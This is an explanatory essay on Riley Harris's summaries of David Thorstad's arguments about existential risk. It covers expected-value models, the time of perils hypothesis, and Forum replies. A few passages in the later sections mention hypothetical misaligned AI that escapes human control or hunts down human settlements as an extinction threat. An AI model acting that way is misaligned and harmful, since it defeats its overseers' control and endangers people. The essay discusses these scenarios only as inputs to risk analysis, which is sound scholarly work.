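# Riley Harris's summaries of David Thorstad's critiques of existential risk reasoning

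## The summaries, their author and the ideas they assume

Between 2022 and 2024, Riley Harris of Oxford University wrote several short, non-technical pieces on the work of David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that preventing human extinction is worth as much as many of his colleagues believe. Three are summaries that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research institute at Oxford, published on its website and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them debate research on the Forum. Thorstad's papers are directly relevant to the movement, which has put substantial resources into reducing the risk of human extinction, especially from artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered diseases.

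The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions that face anyone who wants to do the most good, counting everybody's good equally. By the end of 2018 it had chosen the very far future as its first research focus, according to the institute's Forum post about its plans for 2022, when it had 15 full-time researchers. GPI released most of its research first as working papers. It began to add summaries to reach people outside academic philosophy, according to a note above Tomi Francis's *Summary* of a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values.

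Thorstad was a researcher at GPI, so his criticism came from inside the institute, whose working papers include some of the best-known defences of the views he attacks. He was also a junior research fellow at Kellogg College, Oxford, when he described one of his papers in a *Guest Post* for the university's Practical Ethics blog. By October 2025, when he recorded *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* with the podcast Into AI Safety, he was an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University.

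Harris has written two papers of his own on risk from AI, according to *Riley Harris*, a profile that lists his organisation as Oxford. The profile is on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. He also writes explanations of other people's research, and in September 2023 he started a blog for them, which he introduced in *Announcing Million Year View* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $65,000 for his work on a blog about global priorities research. Replying on the Forum to a reader's comment on a different summary, Harris wrote that such a post "has to reflect the content of the paper". When a summary describes an argument as unconvincing, that judgement is therefore normally Thorstad's, and Harris gives his own opinions in the comments.

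### What Harris wrote, and what he did not

Harris posted the first piece, a note of a few paragraphs, in *rileyharris's Quick takes* (2022) on 27 June 2022. He had been reading Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), a GPI working paper from that March. He took two main results from it: reducing the risk of extinction is probably not overwhelmingly valuable, though it may still be quite valuable, and a higher risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. In an undated comment, Harris listed the paper among eight he was then summarizing. GPI's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* has no summary under that title.

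Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* went up on the Forum on 12 September 2023. The paper appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* the same year. Harris's *Summary* (2023) of "The scope of longtermism" followed on 18 December. GPI's final publication list has that paper as forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. The last of the three, Harris's *Summary* (2024) of "Against the singularity hypothesis", is dated 22 May 2024. It concerns the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. *Philosophical Studies* had put Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) online twelve days earlier, and the paper is in the journal's 2025 volume. Thorstad co-posted this last summary on the Forum and answered some of the objections underneath it.

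Nicholas Kruus, not Harris, wrote the EA Forum summary of Thorstad's "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" (*Ethics*, 2024), which was posted on 10 April 2024. The Forum's listing *Global priorities research* has the post under the name Noah Varley. But the post belongs to a sequence, *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, which also contains an earlier *Summary* of the singularity paper. In a comment under Harris's summary of that paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt named Kruus as the person who had posted the earlier one. Kruus meant the sequence for papers that GPI had not summarised. That fits GPI's publication list, which links a summary for each of the three papers Harris covered but none for "Mistakes".

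### Existential risk and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad opens his guest post with a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit that suggests why extinction might be uniquely bad. It involves two wars, one that kills 99% of living people and one that kills everyone. The first would be worse than anything in history, but the survivors could rebuild and probably would. The second would leave nobody to rebuild, so the loss would include every later generation as well as the remaining 1% of the present one.

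How much that adds depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare the 5,000 years of recorded history with the more than 200,000 years we have left if we last as long as a typical mammalian species, and with the billion or so years for which the Earth may stay habitable. If future people count as much as present ones, nearly everyone who matters may not have been born yet. This reasoning leads easily to longtermism, the view that our morally best options are often those with the best effects on the far future.

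When outcomes are uncertain, the best option is usually taken to be the one with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A rescue certain to save ten people has an expected value of ten lives. A rescue with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100,000 people, and otherwise saving no one, has an expected value of 100 lives. By this measure the second rescue is ten times as good, although it will almost certainly fail.

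Including the long future in the same calculation makes the numbers very large. If eight billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries, there will be 80 million billion lives. An action that raised the chance of securing all of them by one in a trillion would be worth 80,000 lives in expectation. Such reasoning supports what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high expected value. If the thesis is true, these efforts could be far more valuable than relieving present poverty or disease.

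The calculation credits the action with all ten million centuries, which assumes that nothing else could end humanity in the meantime. Thorstad challenges this assumption with a simple model that weights each future century by the chance that humanity survives to see it. The action's value therefore depends a good deal on how dangerous those centuries are.

Many people who accept the astronomical value thesis also think that existential risk is very high. Thorstad (2022), in the Forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls this view existential risk pessimism and cites two estimates for it. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Thorstad rounds these to 20% per century.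 Unlike the conference estimate, Ord's includes catastrophes that leave survivors, and the conference participants were not a neutral sample. These problems matter little for Thorstad's purpose, because he is asking what follows if the pessimists are right and needs only a number that they would accept.

More importantly, both estimates stop at 2100, whereas a rate per century continues to apply. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the cumulative risk is about 89%. Someone can agree with Ord about this century and still reject the 89% figure if they think that the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there (the "time of perils" hypothesis). Without some such fall in risk, pessimism is hard to reconcile with a future of ten million centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that a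 high risk makes the work of reducing it less valuable, contrary to what one would naturally expect.

### How many decisions longtermism covers

"The scope of longtermism" grants that the far future is important and considers how many of our decisions have a best option that is settled by long-term effects. Thorstad thinks very few do, and the first of the three reasons in Harris's summary is *rapid diminution*, the tendency of an action's effects to fade. Harris explains that the further ahead we look, the more lives an action might affect, but the less likely it is to still have the effect we wanted. If that likelihood halves every century while the stakes grow by half, each century adds three quarters as much expected value as the one before, and the total over all future centuries is only four times the first century's value. If the stakes triple instead, each century adds more than the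 last, and the far future outweighs everything else. Thorstad believes that the probabilities usually fall faster than the stakes rise. His most striking evidence is that half a century after cities in Japan and Vietnam were bombed, researchers could find no remaining effect on population size, poverty rates or consumption patterns. Other research points the other way, such as work that traces low social trust and poor economic outcomes in parts of Africa to the slave trade. Thorstad replies that there are few established cases of this kind, that some have other possible explanations, and that they tend to be events that also had enormous short-term effects. The studies cover decades or at most a few centuries, so they cannot settle what happens over millennia, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an ordinary action's effects will last that long.

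The second reason, *washing out*, applies even to effects that last. If an action might turn out enormously good or enormously bad and we cannot tell which, the two possibilities cancel in expectation. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over centuries. Forecasts 20 or 30 years ahead are already poor, and economists and risk analysts often decline to make longer ones. A longtermist also needs to forecast value, which depends on how many people are alive and how healthy and educated they are, among other things. A longtermist could answer that ignorance seldom balances perfectly, and that even the faintest evidence in an action's favour would be enough when the stakes are so large. Thorstad responds that we see only a small and possibly misleading part of the relevant evidence, so a faint signal that an action will help may mainly show that we have missed the evidence against it. This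 is the most debatable step of the three, because it requires us to distrust weak evidence almost entirely when we might simply discount it. The third reason, *option unawareness*, is that people choose among the options that occur to them. In Harris's example, a reader deciding whether to take a break does not consider throwing their shoes out of the window. Similarly, the action with the best long-run effects may not occur to anyone, or we may know of it without recognising its value. Longtermism could then be true of most choices in theory without being true of most that we make in practice. Thorstad does allow exceptions, such as the Space Guard programme, which looked for large rocks on course to hit the Earth. Preventing extinction plainly improves the long-run future, astronomers can predict orbits very far ahead, and people knew that the option existed.

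Readers of the summary took up that exception. Artūrs Kaņepājs commented that effective altruists already recognise these concerns, and therefore concentrate on extinction and similarly permanent changes. He called these "absorbing states", which the world does not leave once it enters them. Unlike a bombed city, an extinct species does not recover, so the effect cannot fade, and nobody needs a detailed forecast of the following centuries to know what it will be. He thought only option unawareness was still a strong objection. Another user, tobytrem, agreed that much longtermist work in practice is about extinction, but thought the paper addresses whether longtermism has any wider implications, a question to which rapid diminution and washing out remain very relevant. A third reader asked whether these concerns were just the familiar "cluelessness" objection, the worry that we cannot know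 whether our actions do good or harm in the long run. Washing out is close to that objection, but rapid diminution differs from it because an effect can fade predictably.

Tobytrem's reading fits the paper well, and on that reading these three arguments largely don't apply to work on extinction. Kaņepājs's point still has a limit, because extinction is permanent but averting it once doesn't make survival permanent. Humanity would still face the next century's risks, and if those are high, averting a catastrophe this century may let it survive only a few more centuries.

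## How the level of risk affects the value of reducing it

Thorstad uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out what those few extra centuries are worth. Harris describes the model in words, but the mathematics is short and most of the argument depends on it.

### The simple model

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

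v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. With a risk of 2%, it is worth 49v, and with a risk of 0.1%, 999v.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, or v/r in total. Multiplying the two cancels r, so the gain is f·v whatever the level of risk, and removing all of this century's risk would add only v. Halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, and halving a 2% risk raises it from 49v to 49.5v, a gain of 0.5v in both cases.

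If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one secures only five centuries' worth of people on average, so a one-in-a-trillion better chance of surviving it is worth 0.04 of a life. In the earlier calculation, the same improvement in the odds was worth 80,000 lives, because survival secured ten million centuries.

Jonas Hallgren, commenting on the Forum version of Harris's summary, thought that something must be wrong, because going from 20% to 10% should be worth ten times as much as going from 2% to 1%. Harris answered that a high rate of extinction also makes the future less valuable. The cut lowers the risk to 10% for this century only, and the risk is 20% again in every later century. Another user, titotal, supplied the totals above (although the comment repeats "20% to 10%" where it means 2% to 1%), and Hallgren accepted the explanation. He was right that the larger cut is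 ten times as likely to prevent an extinction, but preventing one is worth 5v in the riskier world and 50v in the safer one, so the two differences cancel.

The two effects cancel only because the model uses one number for both this century's risk and the risk in each later century. If we write d for the first and r for the second, the future is worth (1 − d)v/r. A proportional cut is then worth more when d is high, as Hallgren expected, and less when r is high. Pessimists who expect the danger to pass soon think d is high and r is low, a view the simple model cannot represent.

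One could also object to comparing equal proportions, since halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad therefore also compares equal percentage points, which weakens the pessimist's case further. Going from 20% to 19% adds 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% adds 0.5v. However, the model has no term for cost. If a large risk is easier to reduce because few people have worked on it, a given budget might remove a bigger share of it, and the money could still be better spent when the risk is high.

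### Lasting effects and growing value

Harris lists three ways Thorstad modifies the model: lasting effects on risk, a higher level of risk, and centuries that become more valuable over time. The first and third change the results, but a higher level of risk is hardly a modification, because r can already take any value.

Titotal gives the example of an invention that permanently halves a 20% risk. The value of the future rises from 4v to 9v, a gain of five centuries of value, whereas halving the risk for one century gains only half a century. In general, permanently cutting the risk by a fraction f adds v/r × f/(1 − f). Starting from 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century, and even a permanent cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. Effects that last a long time but not forever add less value. Removing all risk for N centuries adds N times v, so an institution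 that kept humanity perfectly safe for a thousand years would add ten centuries of value. Thorstad finds it plausible that we could found institutions that reduce risk for several centuries, but not that they or their successors would still be doing so in millions of years.

Later centuries may also be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them, and live longer and better. If the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f·v/r. If it is N² times as valuable, the gain is f·v(2 − r)/r². When the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds 0.5v under the first formula and 4.5v under the second, which is the range in Harris's footnote. When the risk is 2%, the same cut adds 5v and 495v.

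The gap is so wide because growth places most of the value in the distant future, which humanity is very unlikely to reach if the risk is high. With quadratic growth, the fiftieth century from now is worth 2,500v. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long, so the fiftieth century adds only 0.04v to the expected value of the future. If the risk is 2%, the chance is more than a third, and the fiftieth century adds about 900v.

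| Gain from cutting risk by a tenth | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only, constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| This century only, linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| This century only, quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Every century, constant value | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |

In the introduction, Harris says Thorstad found that the case for reducing existential risk is "stronger when the risk is lower". In the simple model, though, the level of risk doesn't affect the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk. The claim holds only if value grows, if the cut is permanent, or if we compare cuts of equal percentage points. It doesn't hold for permanently reaching a fixed level of risk. Lowering the risk to 0.1% forever is worth 995v if we start from 20% and 950v if we start from 2%, so the pessimist gains slightly more. Harris notes that such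 gains are about equal and that the pessimist needs a much larger reduction to obtain them.

Growth can therefore support the astronomical value thesis, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.02% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million times the value of the present century.

### The "repugnant solution"

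Under the formula for permanent cuts, the gain grows without bound as f approaches 1 and is infinite if f equals 1. Harris had noticed this in rileyharris's Quick takes and called it the "repugnant solution". Reducing existential risk to zero in every future century would be infinitely valuable, even if the original risk was tiny and each century was only just better than nothing. The name presumably plays on Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. In Harris's case, endlessly many barely good centuries take the place of the very large population.

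Harris then gave a version that he called Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh any finite cost. If there is a tiny chance that some action would end all risk permanently, that action also has infinite expected value, and "everything breaks". Arepo, a user commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's later post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), pointed out that once one decision has infinite expected value, every decision does, because any other choice still leaves some chance of an infinite outcome. The calculation then gives us no reason to choose one action over another.

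The value is infinite because it adds up centuries without end. If the Earth becomes uninhabitable after ten million centuries and nobody leaves, a perfectly safe future is worth ten million v, an enormous but finite amount. Without such an end date, the total could be infinite even if the risk never reached zero. For example, if the risk started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving forever.

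Thorstad writes that he knows of no proposed intervention that could eliminate existential risk for all time. This is a fair answer to the plain version of the argument but not to the Pascalian version, which requires only a small chance of success. More generally, he doubts that humans could produce infinite value in the finite region of space open to us. He also worries about letting tiny probabilities of huge gains dominate our decisions, and thinks the theory of infinite values is too unsettled to support practical conclusions.

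### "Mistakes in the moral mathematics"

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to other people's published estimates. The "Mistakes" article is based on this working paper, which is the version Kruus summarised.

The first alleged mistake is to work with cumulative risk instead of risk per century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for the next billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would be worth 100 million lives. This holds only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Thorstad argues that this makes a huge change look tiny. If the risk is the same in every century, even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million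 centuries requires (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8, where r is the risk per century. That makes r about 1.8 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimist's 20%.

Thorstad's own figure is a risk of 1.6 in a million per century, which would give humanity about a one in nine million chance of surviving the full billion years. The discrepancy is too small to affect his argument. Kruus gives two inconsistent figures. One is close to one in a million, which is about right, and the other is one in 100 million, which would give humanity a 90% chance of surviving that long. Kruus seems to have put the cumulative figure where the per-century figure belongs, which lends some support to Thorstad's complaint that the two are easy to confuse.

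The second mistake Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three ways of estimating the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But a population that avoids extinction from a pandemic can still die out from something else. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, even if the 1% cut applies in every century. If it applies only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. With the most favourable of the three risk estimates, the cost is $50 to $200 if the cut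 applies in every century and $250 to $1,000 if it applies only in this one.

The size of Thorstad's correction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the total risk is 20%. If the total risk is 1% and the reduction in risk is permanent, the cost returns to the uncorrected estimate of $18 to $50.

The third is to assume that the population will stay near the largest number that the available resources can support. Most demographers expect it to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe. Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which compares spending a million dollars on 10,000 years of healthy life now with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next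 thousand years. The model assumes that a surviving humanity then settles the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. On that assumption, raising the chance of survival is better if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad allows settlers a thousand years to fill each new planet before they move on, which makes the expansion twenty times slower and lowers the threshold to about 0.145%. This would change the decision for someone whose estimate of the risk lies between the two thresholds, but not for someone who puts it at 20%, which is far above both.

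### Are they mistakes?

Ord, whose model Thorstad had borrowed, commented on the Forum post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The title alludes to a chapter by Parfit about errors in how we ordinarily count benefits and harms, and Ord objected that Thorstad had found no errors of that kind. He said that both sides used the same moral mathematics, a large sum of expected wellbeing, and that Thorstad had only replaced some assumptions about future risk and population with more misleading ones. Ord already accepted that a high risk in every century lowers the value of reducing this century's risk, and had made broadly the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

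On Bostrom, Ord agreed that lasting a billion years requires a very low average risk. But he argued that the action Bostrom was evaluating only has to get humanity through the present, as long as there is some chance, say one in a million, that the risk later falls by itself. Ord thought the true chance was much higher, and noted that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. This answers the charge that Bostrom had assumed an enormous reduction in risk without saying so, but it doesn't justify his number. In the Earth-bound scenario, a one-in-a-million chance of long-term safety would reduce the 100 million lives to about 100.

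Ord defended Millett and Snyder-Beattie by arguing that a million years is roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and that permanently high risk is the more contentious assumption. I think he is right that this is a disagreement about the facts.

A species with an expected lifespan of a million years faces a risk of about 0.01% per century. Thorstad's calculation for a reduction in this century's risk alone gives the original $18 to $50 if the risk in later centuries is set to 0.01% instead of 20%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate therefore amounts to assuming a low background risk, and this difference in assumed risk explains the entire factor of 2,000 between the two results.

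Thorstad thanked Ord for the comments, and answered a similar objection at more length in the comments on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (2023), a post from his blog that the user Eevee shared on the Forum. A reader, Dan_Keys, proposed splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years, and a 0.01% chance of then lasting a billion. To raise the overall chance by one in 100 million, we only have to raise the 1% to 1.01%. Thorstad replied that a constant risk can serve as a rough average if the true risk doesn't vary much. He said that anyone who expects the risk to fall steeply has to explain why, given that technology is the main source of risk and is advancing quickly. He didn't think it was enough to attach probabilities to models, because "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather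 statements in need of argument".

That demand is reasonable, but it applies to both sides. A model with a constant 20% risk assigns no probability to a lasting fall in risk, and that assumption needs an argument too. Bentham's Bulldog emphasizes this point, arguing that small probabilities still leave the value of preventing extinction very large. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, that value falls by a factor of 100. A 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population as possible reduces it by another factor of 100. These reductions hardly matter if we start from one estimate of 10^52 possible future lives. Thorstad has since discussed this style of reply on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, where he calls it "the nontrivial probability gambit".

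Thorstad had already described his general strategy as "shedding zeros", in an interview that Leah Pierson quoted under David Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). Critics tell him that their case can survive losing eight orders of magnitude to one argument and nine to another, but he doubts that it can survive losing them all. That depends on the size of the original estimate. The biosecurity estimate beat the $100 benchmark by a factor of between two and six, so a correction by a factor of 2,000 overturns that result. No correction in the paper is large enough to cancel out an estimate of 10^52 lives, but an estimate that large gets nearly all its value from futures that are very unlikely to happen. Ord suggested that this reliance on unlikely futures would have been a better thing to criticize. A critic could accept the longtermists'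 figures as roughly correct expected values, and ask whether we should choose by expected value when so much of it comes from the extreme end of the distribution.

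## Whether existential risk will soon fall to a very low level

Pessimists can still accept the astronomical value thesis if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations on many planets that discover science, gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn to control that power or die out. He called this dangerous stage the "time of perils".

Harris describes the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that elevated risk will last fewer than 50 centuries, risk will then be below 1% per century, and centuries will keep growing in value. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad defines it more loosely, as the claim that risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives. His definition doesn't include growing value. Harris's two figures come from a passage about when the hypothesis stops helping the pessimist,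 so they are outer limits, and meeting them is not enough for the hypothesis to help.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and s in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then adds

f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is never more than f·v. The rest is the value of the safe future, v(1 − s)/s, multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. To reach it, humanity has to survive this century because of the cut and then get through the other N − 1 perilous centuries. Thorstad works out the gain from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth:

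| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The paper's text gives 160v for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, but the formula and table give 16v. A perilous period of 49 centuries followed by a risk of 0.9% would fit both of Harris's figures, and the cut would then be worth only 0.1v.

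The cut can be worth far more if value grows over time. If growth is quadratic, as in one of Thorstad's own models, the cut is worth about 32,000v when two perilous centuries come before a risk of 1%, and about 700,000v when 50 perilous centuries come before a risk of 0.01%. It drops to about 6v only when both the number of perilous centuries and the later risk are at their limits. These results conflict with Thorstad's claim that near either limit it is very hard to see how further changes to the model could produce a very high value. However, the large totals require growth to continue for hundreds or thousands of centuries, which is a large assumption.

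Harris calls the hypothesis "much more powerful" than the earlier changes to the simple model and says that it combines them. Larks, a Forum user, asked why, since we could get through a time of perils without affecting later risk. Larks is right about the logic, because the figures in the table assume constant value and an action that changes only this century's risk. The hypothesis is still demanding, because risk has to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands and then stay low.

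A short time of perils also reverses the lesson of Thorstad's title. If the danger ends after this century, halving a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, as Jonas Hallgren had expected. More generally, if the danger lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, the value of a proportional cut in this century's risk varies with r(1 − r)^(N−1), which increases with r until r reaches 1/N. Starting from a 20% risk, a higher risk therefore makes the cut more valuable if the perilous period is shorter than five centuries, and less valuable if it is longer.

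### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Thorstad told Dan_Keys that anyone who expects risk to fall steeply has to explain why, since the technology behind that risk keeps advancing. His paper examines three explanations.

Sagan said that our power has outgrown our wisdom, and that we will be safer when wisdom catches up. Ord similarly compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad complains that neither author explains why these virtues should grow so much or how they would reduce risk so far, and he tests two of them himself. One is unity. A united humanity would consider everyone's safety, while a national government considers mainly its own citizens. But many countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government considers by at most twenty. Even if risk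 fell in proportion, a 20% risk would fall only to 1%. However, this calculation covers only how much governments care about the risk. Unity might also remove some of the causes, such as war between great powers, and the limit of twenty doesn't apply to that effect.

Governments can become more patient by giving future generations more of a voice, for example through citizens' assemblies or special commissioners, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. He allows that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough to bring existential risk very low, but he claims that nobody has yet argued this in detail.

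Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more precise argument in a 2020 GPI working paper. Economists had suggested that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner proposed the same pattern for existential risk. In his model, risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety measures, and ε and β are constants for how strongly each affects risk. If ε and β are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so safety has to grow faster than consumption for risk to fall. A rich society has good reason to arrange this, because its people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Aschenbrenner proved that under a range of conditions, the best division of labour between the two sectors pushes risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance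 of lasting billions of years.

Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis (Harris says "the best"), but he doubts it applies to the risks pessimists fear most. Engineered diseases and misaligned AI become more dangerous as technology advances, whereas in the model, danger comes from consumption. One could defend Aschenbrenner's choice by arguing that knowing how to build a weapon harms nobody until someone builds it. Thorstad also doubts that more workers can always make us safer. Full protection from asteroids would require technology to deflect them, and Ord thinks developing it could be a mistake, because people might use it to steer asteroids towards us. Aschenbrenner's result also describes what a society should do, but real countries have an incentive to leave global safety to others, and politicians face elections every few years.

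In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which replaced the 2020 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They argue that speeding up all sectors equally may raise the risk per period in the short run but usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough to want more safety sooner. In this version, risk rises and then falls as technology advances, which partly answers Thorstad's first objection. His objection about real-world policy remains, because the fall in risk still depends on good policy and a sufficiently extreme failure could outweigh it. A December 2025 version adds that stopping progress isn't safe either once a risky technology exists, and that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive.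 None of these results show when risk will peak. If the peak were 2,000 years away, a pessimist who expects a 20% risk per century until then would give humanity about a 1% chance of surviving to reach it.

The third explanation is that humanity will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. This would be a good defence against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk over the next century at only one in 10,000 for all natural causes, compared with one in ten for misaligned AI. If AI can follow people to other planets, settling them cannot bring the total risk much below one in ten. Thorstad accepts that a civilization spread over many light years might have time to prepare for a threat from another system, but he thinks such a civilization is many millennia away.

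In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations and political theory at the University of Nottingham, answers that only a few settlements need to survive. He expects some groups to leave Earth to escape its dangers, and to cut off communication so that hostile AI or harmful ideas cannot reach them. Titotal replied that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could also send machines to the rest of the solar system, where people would be more vulnerable. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but titotal pointed out that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth. An AI that wanted every available resource would have a reason to attack both. Settlement within the solar system therefore adds little protection against an AI already expected to kill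 everyone on Earth, although it could help considerably with wars and accidental pandemics.

### The argument from AI

Larks's more serious complaint was that the paper is a strawman because it leaves out AI, the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Thorstad mentions this argument only in a footnote, where he says that AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but that the question is too difficult to address in one paper.

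Titotal defended Thorstad, arguing that a paper should be about one thing and that the three arguments Thorstad chose are the most popular in the academic literature. Titotal thought the paper's main achievement was showing that the astronomical value thesis depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which many people had thought was independent of it. Larks would have accepted a paper that stopped there, but objected that Thorstad spends 14 pages attacking arguments for the hypothesis and then draws conclusions as if he had refuted it. Titotal conceded that AI deserved more than a footnote.

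The paper's wording is more careful than Larks suggests, since Thorstad calls the three arguments "inconclusive" and makes some of his conclusions conditional on rejecting the hypothesis. Harris's version, that "it seems unlikely that we live in the time of perils", is stronger than these arguments support. In his 2022 Forum post, Thorstad explicitly limited the claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI and concluded that it had become more important to find out whether superintelligent AI would end the danger. Harris's summary omits that conclusion.

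In a comment on Harris's summary, Jeremy Gillen argued that we can probably influence how AI is built, and that an AI with the right goals should permanently reduce other existential risks. Titotal thought such an AI might reduce these risks, but that it was wishful thinking to expect it to keep them all close to zero forever.

Wei Dai asked what could possibly cause a 10% risk per century forever. At some point civilization may reach technological maturity, having nearly all the economic productivity and control over nature that it could ever achieve. It could then build defences against every known threat without worrying that a new invention would defeat them. The risk would stay at 10% only if some threat had no defence, or had one so expensive that nobody would pay for it. Wei Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at about 20%.

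The argument from technological maturity is the best reply to Thorstad's point about increasingly dangerous technology, because new inventions can't keep adding to the risk once there is nothing left to invent. It has two gaps. First, Gerald Monroe pointed out that AI might try to escape human control in any century, as long as it remains more capable than we are. Second, maturity has to come soon if the risk before it is high. AI could bring it about much faster than human researchers could, so the argument depends heavily on how quickly AI improves.

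In the thread that Mathers started in 2025, a user called JWS asked why longtermists who are pessimistic about AI don't give their money to the Against Malaria Foundation instead. One answer, based on the time of perils model, is that if a well-aligned AI would end the danger, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth the same whether someone expects a 90% or a 10% chance of disaster.

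### How likely the hypothesis has to be

Thorstad asks whether we have good reason to believe in a time of perils. Many of his critics reply that they only need to give it a small probability.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect 10,000 more centuries on average, so cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% adds 100v. If the risk instead stays at 20% in every later century, the same cut adds 0.05v. Someone who gives the time of perils a probability of only 1% should expect a gain of 0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.05v, or about 1.05v. About 95% of that gain comes from a hypothesis they think is almost certainly false.

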